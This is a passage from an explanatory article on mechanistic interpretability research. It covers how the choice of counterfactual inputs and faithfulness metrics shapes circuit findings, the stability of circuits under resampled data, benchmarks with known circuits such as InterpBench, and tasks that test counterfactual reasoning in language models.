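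The order reversed on MIB's own test, which removes wrongly answered prompts and counts only the correct answer as a pass. Training on gold labels scored 71.45% and training on the model's distribution scored 70.03%, a difference within the variation between runs. For the multiple-choice task with a known algorithm, dropping the correctness filter from PSI's training lowered the score by 0.9 points in Gemma-2 2B and 1.8 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, so training can keep wrongly answered prompts when the target is the model's own answer.

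## How much does the result depend on the pairs chosen?

If two sums both involve a carry, swapping the carry between them doesn't change the answer. The same is true of anything else the two prompts share, so the choice of counterfactual input determines which parts of the model can show an effect.

### The counterfactual input sets the question

For the sentence "When Nick and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one possible counterfactual input replaces Nick with a random name, such as Anna. John is the repeated name in both prompts, so swapping the components that detect the repetition should have very little effect. The pair tests why the model predicts "Nick" rather than a name that isn't in the sentence.

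Another counterfactual input keeps both names but has Nick give the drink. The prompts then differ in which name is repeated, so the pair tests how the model chooses between the two names it has read. Mueller and colleagues treat these tests as different tasks. In their benchmark, MIB, they fix the counterfactual inputs for each prompt in advance so that everyone who uses it studies the same question.

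Neither pair can show how the model predicts that a name should come next, because a name comes next in every prompt. Setting components to zero would remove this shared information too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend setting components to zero for researchers who want to include the step of predicting a name, and replacing them with averages over similar prompts for those who want to take that step for granted.

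One paper demonstrates the difference between swapping in values from another string and setting them to zero, using a tiny network whose weights come from a known program. At each position in a string, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections passes on only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every string, so swapping in values from another string doesn't change the output, and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the connection to zero removes the position information and breaks the network.

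The correct circuit (the subset of components and connections that produces the behavior) therefore includes this connection under one test and excludes it under the other, even though the program is known exactly. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues judged three automatic search methods against the circuit needed under zeros, although the methods searched with swaps, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on single connections and judged all three against the circuit needed under swaps. All three recovered it perfectly.

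### One circuit, many scores

Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behavior, by replacing the values of everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues list six choices this involves, including what to replace, at which token positions and with which values. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination of these choices.

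Their main case is a circuit for the name task that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small and published in 2023. Its score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model favor the right name over the wrong one:

$$
\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}} - M_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100\%
$$

$F$ stands for the model's scores for the two names when only the circuit is intact, and $M$ for the full model's scores. Wang and colleagues reported 87% when they replaced the outputs of whole components with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues changed one part of this procedure at a time.

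| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace single connections instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Take values from individual prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences whose answer is the second name, not the first | Higher |
| Average the percentages, not the score gaps | Much higher |

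The first row casts some doubt on the original claim, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections. A score well over 100% means the isolated circuit favors the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

The last row reflects how the average is calculated. Suppose the full model favors the right name by 4 points on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit favors it by 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Real prompts varied far more, and a few scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The 87% therefore describes the average fairly but many individual prompts poorly.

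A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays shows why averages and counterfactual inputs can disagree. The model, Pythia 2.8B, had to choose between three sports. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in it with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those values pushed it toward the other athlete's sport. The circuit scored zero under this second test too. (The researchers who found it were looking for where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed a complete circuit, so the zero doesn't refute them.)

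These results come from small models that were already old in 2024, but the problem is in the measurement, so using a larger model wouldn't remove it.

### Searching with averages or with counterfactual inputs

The same choice arises when researchers search for a circuit. Mueller and colleagues estimated how much replacing each connection in a model would change the output. They kept the most important 0.1% of connections, then 0.2%, and so on up to the whole model, measuring faithfulness at each size. Their circuit-model distance is the average gap between these scores and perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. The table gives the distance on the name task.

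| Values used in the search | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual inputs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| None (random circuit) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The gap in GPT-2 small is less decisive than it looks, because Mueller and colleagues scored every circuit with counterfactual inputs. Circuits found with averages were therefore scored by a different test from the one used to select them. They say they expected the result for this reason, and add that counterfactual inputs also locate the distinction within each pair more precisely.

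One column of their results avoids the problem. They trained a network to contain a known circuit for the name task, then checked whether each search ranked the true connections above the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the search with averages scored 0.78 and the one with counterfactual inputs scored 0.73. A single artificial network isn't enough to show which is better, but much of the large advantage of counterfactual inputs in GPT-2 small probably comes from the scoring.

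### Drawing the pairs again

A dataset is only a sample of the possible pairs, even when the type of counterfactual input is fixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much circuits change when the sample changes. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B on three tasks: the name task, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year.

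The researchers varied the data in three ways. They resampled the original pairs 100 times with replacement, so each new dataset repeated some pairs and left out others. They also generated new datasets from the same templates and paraphrased the prompts. After each change, they searched for the circuit again. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

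| Change to the data | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, resampled | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New pairs from the same templates | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

With an overlap of 0.56, two circuits of 100 connections each would have about 72 in common. Oddly, resampling old pairs changed the circuits more than generating new pairs did. This may be partly because a resampled dataset leaves out about a third of the original pairs and so has less variety. The error for paraphrased prompts is hard to compare with the others because it excludes the verb task. On that task, the outputs of circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model differed from the full model's about three times in four.

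Some of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of replacing each connection in GPT-2 small on the name task, one input at a time. The effect of a typical connection varied between inputs by about half its average size. The variation was larger with the fast approximation that most searches use, often exceeding the average effect.

The settings of the search mattered even more. For the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one search used averages and found 28 connections. Another used counterfactual inputs, combined the scores differently and found 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (a reported overlap of 0.086), yet their errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20. On the name task the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but this isn't very informative because those circuits reproduced the model poorly. They had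 at most 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs.

Méloux and colleagues also made counterfactual inputs by adding random noise to the representation of the prompt. The circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise, so the result depends on how much the two inputs differ as well as how they differ.

### Different circuits that behave alike

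The two circuits for the date task raise the possibility that a model has many equally good circuits for one computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task. The model reads a list such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. In the counterfactual input, random words replace the second A B C, so there is nothing to copy.

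One study kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the model's training text. It used three independent datasets for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Average overlap between circuits ranged from 0.79 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which might suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

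Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing connections do. They started from a common core, the connections found in all five conditions, and added those found in only one. The added connections helped with other words 81–97% as much as with the words they came from, which suggests they are not specialized. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit.

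Repeating the search within a band also produced circuits with different connections but similar accuracy. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three extractions. Yet circuits performed almost equally well on the dataset they came from and on the other two, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) between bands was also at least 0.94 in the four larger models.

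A method that never finds differences would also produce these results, so Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two rules: copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from memory under another. In six networks they confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and their procedure detected the difference.

But the circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits.

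This partly answers the variance analysis, because low overlap alone is weak evidence that a model uses different mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core might lie beneath the changing connections, but they also found high circuit error, which redundancy can't explain. The search method may explain some of that error. Makou and colleagues removed connections one at a time and checked the effect, and their circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Circuits of the same size kept 2–15% when they were found with a ranking method that Méloux and colleagues had used.

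The objection about the choice of counterfactual input still applies, because Makou and colleagues searched for circuits using only one kind. When they replaced the values outside their circuits with zeros, the performance of the circuits in the three largest models fell to near chance. Their evidence that different circuits perform the same task is therefore strongest for how a model continues a repeated sequence, which is what their pairs test. Most of this evidence comes from simple copying, with a smaller replication on verb agreement.

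### Every edit also changes the wording

Counterfactual pairs are also common in tests that look only at a model's outputs. To test whether a medical model is sensitive to a patient's gender, a researcher can change "he" to "she" and count how often the diagnosis changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that this edit changes the wording as well as the gender, and that language models often change their answers when only the wording changes.

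Interchange interventions have a similar problem, so researchers compare them with swaps of random subspaces. Yang and colleagues propose an equivalent baseline for prompts. For each targeted edit, they also paraphrase the same prompt, changing about the same share of its tokens. They test whether the targeted edit changes the output more than the paraphrase does.

They first tried this on 919 medical exam questions where the patient's gender should make no difference. In an 8-billion-parameter model, swapping the gender changed 14.9% of answers and paraphrasing changed 14.1%, a difference well within chance. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference was statistically significant, but paraphrasing alone would have produced most of the 7.4%.

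A targeted edit and the paraphrase it is compared with need to change a similar amount of text. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the share of altered answers on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. The lighter the paraphrase relative to the targeted edit, the more damaging the edit would look.

Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a dataset on which models had seemed sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. It has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about care. They tested four edits on two Llama models: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases and adding emotional language. They compared these edits with the paraphrases using five measures of change, for a total of 120 comparisons. Only five were significant, all for emotional language in the smaller model.

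Yang and colleagues sampled each unedited prompt repeatedly to measure random variation in the models' answers. The original effect exceeded this variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 failed the comparison with paraphrases.

A test this strict might miss real effects, so they also asked the models "Is this patient male?" before and after swapping the gender. The answer changed in 87% of cases in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one, far above the paraphrase baseline. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, had almost no effect.

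But counting changed answers doesn't show whether an edit pushes them in one direction, as a gender swap might, or in all directions, as a paraphrase might. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured direction, using short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" by about 0.5. The model was usually so confident that this shift rarely changed its answer, and the gender swap changed answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

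The negative results also need caution, because the MedPerturb comparisons used only 100 descriptions and could have missed modest effects. A paraphrase may also slightly change the meaning of a medical description, which raises the baseline and makes a real effect harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, which leaves open whether gender itself had an effect.

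## Can the test recover an algorithm known to be there?

Nobody knows which algorithm an ordinary language model learned, so nobody can say how often a false hypothesis gets a high score or a true one gets a low score. When two searches find different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small, researchers can compare the circuits' scores but can't check which circuit is right. They also can't check whether a high-level causal model that reaches an IIA of 0.9 is right.

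When the true circuit is unknown, researchers have sometimes scored search methods against circuits found by hand. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked one such circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found for the name task. They swapped GPT-2 small's components one at a time across 10,000 prompts, and some components outside the circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. Swapping one block of neurons in the first layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues had not studied that block, so a search that finds it scores lower when judged against their circuit.

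### Training a network to follow a given algorithm

A tool called Tracr starts with a short program and computes the weights of a network that carries it out, such as the network above that outputs the proportion of "x" characters. The algorithm is then known, but the network is very unlike a trained one because most of its weights are zero and each quantity is stored separately. A search that succeeds on this network may therefore fail on a trained one.

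Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to follow the same kind of program. They started from interchange intervention training (Geiger and colleagues, 2022). In this method, the researcher chooses which component should hold each causal variable, swaps that component between two inputs, and adjusts the network's weights until the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

This training can miss components that affect the output when they shouldn't. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2. Suppose it adds the values of three components, and only A should matter. Training could produce A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. B and C cancel out, so the network is always right. With a base input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 4, swapping A gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. But swapping B alone gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the answer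 should stay 5. Ordinary interchange intervention training never swaps B, so it never corrects the problem.

Strict interchange intervention training closes the loophole. It penalizes the network in three situations:

1. The network gives a wrong answer when nobody intervenes.
2. Someone swaps a component that holds a variable, and the output differs from the algorithm's prediction.
3. Someone swaps a component that holds no variable, and the output differs from the right answer to the base input.

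Gupta and colleagues also trained networks without the third penalty. These reached an IIA of 100%, yet components outside the intended circuit still affected their outputs. A perfect IIA therefore shows that the chosen components behave as predicted, but the rest of the network may also contribute to the output. With the third penalty, swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the answer. In the 17 networks they examined, no such component changed it more than 9% of the time.

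The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 very small networks. Of these, 85 follow algorithms taken from short programs, and one follows a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task. That network has six layers and hidden vectors of 64 numbers.

Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits used as the answer key may not be entirely true. When they set components to zero instead of swapping them, some outside the circuit had large effects, though they note that many researchers consider zeros unreliable. In one network, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers. The third penalty allows a component to contribute the same amount on every input, so, as with the "x" network, the known circuit is correct when tested with swaps but not necessarily when tested with zeros.

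### How the search methods scored

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. Each method can be set to keep more or fewer connections. Keeping more includes more of the true connections but also more false ones. The ROC curve plots the share of true connections included against the share of false connections included, and the area under it (AUROC) summarizes all the settings in one number.

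The area is also the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a method ranks five connections in the order true, false, true, false, false. The true connection ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false connection, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

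ACDC was the strongest method. It goes through the connections one at a time and drops those whose removal barely changes the output. It did significantly better than three of its four rivals and was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several points. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients (how quickly the output changes as each internal value changes), and its basic version did poorly. When one result was picked at random from ACDC and one from subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off, ACDC's had about a 74% chance of scoring higher. Conmy and colleagues had found little difference between these two methods in 2023, when they relied mostly on circuits found by hand.

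MIB's network with a known name-task circuit is also an InterpBench network. The best method Mueller and colleagues tried on it had an AUROC of 0.81, while random circuits scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best method is clearly better than chance, but on average a true connection still ranks below 19% of the false ones. If a network had 20 true connections among 1,000, about 186 false connections would rank above a true one on average. A researcher who kept only the top 20 could miss much of the circuit.

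### Several perfect circuits for XOR

InterpBench assumes that each network has one correct circuit, because the designers put it there. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee a single correct circuit, as a very small task called XOR ("exclusive or") shows. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and is true when exactly one of them is 1. It has only four possible inputs, so a researcher can test them all.

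A hypothetical network has four neurons that detect when at least one input is 1 (P), both inputs are 1 (Q), only the first is 1 (R) and only the second is 1 (S). It computes P − Q + R + S and outputs "true" if the total exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs | P | Q | R | S | P − Q | R + S | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
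| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

Without R and S, the network still gets all four inputs right by checking for "at least one but not both". Without P and Q, it gets them right by checking for "only the first or only the second". No other inputs exist, so collecting more data can't distinguish the two circuits. They are also the same size, so preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help.

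Interchange interventions show that the full network follows neither algorithm, although each circuit can do the task alone. If the network relied on "at least one but not both", swapping Q from the counterfactual input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 1) would make the answer false. But the total is 1 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 1, so the answer stays true. If it relied on the other algorithm, swapping S from (0, 0) into (0, 1) would make the answer false, but the total is again 1. The answer stays true in both tests because each pair of neurons acts as a backup for the other.

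Trained networks have the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the 2025 paper that described the "what-then-where" approach, used small XOR networks to test both that approach and the reverse, in which the researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it. Neither gave a unique explanation. A commentary on this work, *paper spotlight is interpreting neural networks mathematically well defined* (2025), accepts that several explanations can be valid at once if each describes the network at a different level of abstraction. That may be reasonable for someone who wants a useful description, but it doesn't help someone who claims that the network uses one algorithm rather than another.

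### Telling the candidates apart

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* is part of a series of experiments on a trained XOR network small enough that every possible circuit can be listed. Several circuits had perfect accuracy. Neither adding noise to the inputs nor using unusual inputs such as (0, 10) separated the two leading candidates. Changing individual neurons within their normal range favored one, but only slightly.

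For each circuit, the experimenters then took two inputs with different answers and copied either the whole circuit or the rest of the network from one run into the other.

| Test | What they copied | Result expected of a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit, from the first run into the second | The first answer returns |
| Necessity | The circuit, from the second run into the first | The first answer disappears |
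| Completeness | The surroundings, from the first run into the second | The first answer doesn't return |
| Independence | The surroundings, from the second run into the first | The first answer remains |

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only one had the highest score for completeness, and the same one came first for independence. What separated the candidates was therefore the effect of everything outside them, which a researcher who tests only the proposed circuit never measures. (Sufficiency and independence both seem to combine the circuit from one run with the surroundings from the other. They can give different results, presumably because the network recomputes whatever the experimenter doesn't copy.)

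The winning circuit may not be the true one. The experimenters knew that the network computed XOR but had no independent record of how. Several versions of the winning circuit used the same neurons with different connections and had the same scores, so the tests could not distinguish between them, even with only four inputs and a complete list of circuits.

### Checking every step of the algorithm

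Both the circuit tests and IIA evaluate an explanation based on the network's final output. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) argue that an explanation should also predict the network's intermediate states. They divide the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps, and define one translation from the network's internal values to the algorithm's symbols and another from symbols back to internal values. An explanation must satisfy four axioms, each with a permitted error rate ε.

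| Axiom | What must agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's translated state and the algorithm's state, after running both from the start to a given step |
| Component equivalence | The same two states, when the algorithm starts from the network's own state one step earlier |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's answer before and after the algorithm replaces all steps up to a given one |
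| Component replaceability | The network's answer before and after the algorithm replaces one step |

The third axiom, for example, requires that

$$
\Pr_x\big[\, t(x) = t_{>i}\big(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(x))\big) \,\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon
$$

Here $t(x)$ is the network's answer to the input $x$, and $h_{\le i}$ is the algorithm up to step $i$. The translation $\gamma_i$ turns the algorithm's symbols into internal values, and $t_{>i}$ is the rest of the network.

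The axioms about whole prefixes are needed because small errors can accumulate in a way that checking each step separately would not reveal. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, the explanation as a whole is wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer network they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. Each input is a formula like "(a or b) and (b or not c)", but with ten bracketed clauses and up to five variables. The network has to determine whether any choice of true and false values makes the whole formula true, and it was right on 99.76% of test formulas. The researchers had not built an algorithm into the network, so they had to work out its method afterwards.

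In their explanation, the first layer sorts the formula into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer then test the formula against the 32 possible combinations of values. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network classifies the formula as satisfiable. This is a brute-force search, although much more efficient methods exist for 2-SAT.

Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simple description lists combinations that activate each neuron. The detailed one uses decision trees, which can also represent combinations that make a neuron less active. The error rates below are the upper ends of confidence intervals.

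| What the test measures | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted state of the 34 neurons is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacing the network up to these neurons changes its answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

Someone who tested only the answers would choose the simple description, even though it is much worse at predicting what the neurons do. (The first row is a strict measure, since one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as an error.) Palumbo and colleagues make the same criticism of IIA, which does not directly compare internal states. An interchange intervention can expose a wrong intermediate step only if the error affects the output on some pair.

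Applying the axioms also involves judgment, because the researcher chooses the translations. To get the low rates in the second row, Palumbo and colleagues had to set active neurons well above the threshold for counting as active. Without this boost, replacement changed 13.5% of answers with the simple description and 24.9% with the decision trees.

Palumbo and colleagues' second test case was Nanda and colleagues' well-known 2023 explanation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The explanation passed perfectly when two internal states counted as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. It failed on essentially every input when the test instead compared the states of one component after rounding to one decimal place.

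### From small networks to ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that can't find the circuit in these networks won't give faithful results in the largest language models. Their results suggest that basic edge attribution patching is an exception. It did badly, but they found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because training had pushed both kinds of swap to 100%. If so, the method failed because of how they built the networks, and it might do better on an ordinary model.

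Success on InterpBench is even harder to generalize to language models. Each InterpBench network performs one task, while a language model performs many tasks with the same neurons and may store several unrelated quantities in the same place. Gupta and colleagues also trained the networks to respond correctly to swaps, which favors methods that make swaps, such as ACDC.

The benchmark also covers only part of what researchers claim about language models. Its scores measure how well a method finds the right connections, not how well it chooses between two algorithms that might run on them. It also assigns variables to whole components. Gupta and colleagues leave subspaces like those DAS finds to future work, so their results don't show how often a learned subspace produces the predicted answers in a way the model doesn't normally use.

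Networks with known algorithms are most useful for finding flaws in a test. A single network with an IIA of 100% and active components outside its circuit shows that a perfect score doesn't rule out contributions from components outside the circuit, whatever the network's size. Estimating how often this happens in ordinary language models would require networks much more like them, in which many tasks share the same components and at least some of the algorithms are known.

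## How is a counterfactual reasoning task made resistant to shortcuts?

Unlike an interchange intervention, a counterfactual reasoning task needs only a prompt and an answer. But a question about what would have happened can have a shortcut that ignores what actually happened, so task writers look for items on which such shortcuts fail.

### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided counterfactual reasoning into three steps:

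1. Infer the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened (abduction).
2. Change the condition that the question asks about, and leave the hidden circumstances as they were (intervention).
3. Compute the new outcome (prediction).

Suppose a quantity y follows the rule y = 2x + u, where u stands for everything else that affected y in this case. Someone observes x = 3 and y = 7 and asks what y would have been if x had been 5. The first step solves for u, which is 7 − 6 = 1. The second step sets x to 5 and keeps u at 1. The third step computes y = 10 + 1 = 11.

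The first step makes the question counterfactual. Without an observed case, the question is only what y will be when x is 5, and the best answer is the average of y over the possible values of u. Pearl calls this weaker kind of question interventional.

Several shortcuts skip the first step. The table compares the answers they produce on this item and on an item where u = 0 and the observed y is 6.

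| Method | Answer when u = 1 | Answer when u = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Infer u and keep it | 11 | 10 |
| Ignore u | 10 | 10 |
| Repeat the observed y | 7 | 6 |
| Scale y in proportion to x | 11.7 | 10 |

A solver that ignores u, or one that scales, would go undetected on the item with u = 0. As with counterfactual pairs, the designer has to first work out what each competing solver would answer, then keep the items on which those answers differ.

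A solver can always reach the right answer without computing u. It can start from the observed 7 and add 2 for each unit by which x rises, which gives 11. This is algebraically the same as computing u first, so no item can distinguish the two methods. Testing whether a model stores u separately would require an interchange intervention. If the model does store it, replacing a u of 1 with a u of 4 should change the answer from 11 to 14.

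Task designers can easily leave out the first step by accident. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four stages: identifying the variables, working out how they affect each other, finding the changed condition and predicting the new outcome. In the paper's example, a student from a low-income family scores 78 in an exam without tutoring. The formula for predicting the score with tutoring uses only the tutoring and the student's background. It gives 85, and would also give 85 for a student from the same background who had scored 60. Altered-rule tasks such as addition in base 9 also skip the first step, because the question contains everything the solver needs.

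### A transformer trained on the equation

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a version of this problem that used numbers instead of text. Each sequence had up to 50 pairs of x and y that followed the rule y = βx + u. The multiplier β stayed the same within a sequence and changed between sequences, while every pair had its own u. The sequence then gave the index of one pair and a new value of x, and the model had to predict what y would have been in that pair with the new x.

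No sequence states β, so the model has to estimate it from the whole list. It also has to find the indexed pair and copy its values. If that pair is $(x_z, y_z)$ and the new value is $x'$, the answer is

$$
y' = y_z + \beta\,(x' - x_z)
$$

This method starts from the observed outcome and never computes the hidden quantity u. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo prove that a similar formula exists whenever, for a given x, each outcome fits only one value of u. In those cases, counterfactual reasoning amounts to copying observed values and applying an estimated function to them. The estimate is unnecessary for some rules, such as y = βxu, where the answer is $y_z x'/x_z$ and can be found by scaling the observed outcome in proportion to x, without knowing β.

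The researchers then varied the network to see which parts mattered. A transformer layer normally contains attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Versions with only attention improved as the list of pairs grew. A version with only the feed-forward parts did no better than always guessing the average, because nothing about the earlier pairs could reach the position where the model answers. Three recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, learned the task without attention, and with long lists two of them did about as well as the transformer.

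Depth also helped. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo kept the total at eight attention heads, and error fell as they spread the heads over more layers. A single layer with all eight heads did no better with 50 pairs than with one, so it apparently learned nothing from the additional pairs. The third factor was the diversity of the training data. A hidden setting determined the typical values of β and u in each sequence, and the researchers limited how many settings occurred in training. Error fell as the number of settings rose, even on test data whose settings came from a different distribution, and the models needed about ten settings.

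A low error doesn't prove that the model used the indexed pair, though. Within a sequence, the values of u have a variance of only 1 around their average, while the answers have a variance of 169. A solver that used β and the average u but ignored the index would therefore have a mean squared error of 1, less than 1% of the answers' variance.

The difference matters for three harder versions of the task, on which Miller, Schölkopf and Guo compare the model's error only with the variance of the answers. One version uses the rule y = βxu, rescaled so that the answers have a variance of 1. On that version, a solver that ignored the index would have an error of about 0.046, and one that copied the pair exactly would have an error of zero. The better of their two transformers had an error of 0.044. On the other two versions, which pass βx + u through a curve, the solver that ignored the index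 would do about as well as the transformer or better. This calculation is rough, because the test had only 100 sequences and the imagined solver knows values that the transformer had to estimate. A direct check would change only the index and test whether the answer shifts by the difference between the two pairs' values of u.

The evidence from inside the model is also limited. It comes from a different task, in which a model is given a simulated history of predator and prey numbers and predicts how they would have changed from another starting point with the same random disturbances. In an eight-layer attention-only model, the first layer attended to the marker between the two histories and the second moved information forward by one step. The published attention patterns don't include the observed history, so they can't show whether the model reads the disturbances from it. The researchers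 also didn't swap any internal states, which would have tested whether the answers depend on these patterns.

### Programs with a hidden value

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses similar questions about short computer programs. The prompt shows a function with a known input x and a hidden input r, along with the output of one call. The model must then work out what the output could have been for a different x, with everything else unchanged. Running the program gives the correct answer, so nobody has to judge whether a "what if" story is plausible.

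In one of their functions, r is a whole number from 2 to 8 and the output follows these rules:

- If x is above 15 and r is below 5, the output is x + r.
- If x is above 15 and r is 5 or more, the output is x × r.
- If x is 15 or less, the output is r − x.

Suppose the output was 20 when x was 16. Only r = 4 fits, so the output would have been −6 if x had been 10. A solver that assumes r is 3 would answer −7, and one that lowers the output by 6 because x fell by 6 would answer 14.

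Several hidden values can fit the same observation. If this function returned only the remainder after division by 3, the observed output would be 2, which fits an r of 4, 5 or 8. An x of 20 could then give 0 or 1, so a complete answer must list both. Vashishtha and colleagues report how often the list is exactly right and a second score that gives partial credit.

Each question also has a matched version that reveals r and leaves the program unchanged. The solver still has to change x and run the program, but no longer has to infer anything from the observed call. Comparing the two versions therefore isolates the first of Pearl's steps. Vashishtha and colleagues wrote word problems in both versions too, with these results:

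| Model | Hidden value revealed (%) | Hidden value not revealed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.4 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4 | 39.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.5 | 73.1 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.7 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 95.1 | 82.2 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 68.6 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 75.3 | 60.7 | 14.6 |

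Every model did worse when it had to infer the hidden value than when the value was revealed, but the gap didn't shrink steadily as models got larger or better at the easier version. GPT-4o had the second-highest score with the value revealed and the largest gap.

On the programs, Vashishtha and colleagues report drops of 25–40% for strong models of the time, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. When the prompt revealed the hidden values, o4-mini was nearly perfect. When it didn't, the model's exact-match score was 90% on long if–else programs, 76% on short ones, 74% on programs with while loops and 42% on programs with three hidden values.

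The gap may partly reflect the number of answers. There is only one correct output when the prompt reveals r, but there may be several when r is hidden, and the model fails if it misses any of them. With partial credit, o4-mini's score rises from 76% to 91% on the short programs and from 42% to 52% on those with three hidden values. So on the short programs, it often found some of the possible outputs but not all.

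### A word problem with an easier solution

One of the published word problems has a shortcut that its matched version doesn't reveal. Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unknown service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total, and the question is what 11 would cost. The intended method is to find the fee, $0.50, and then calculate the new total, $648.78.

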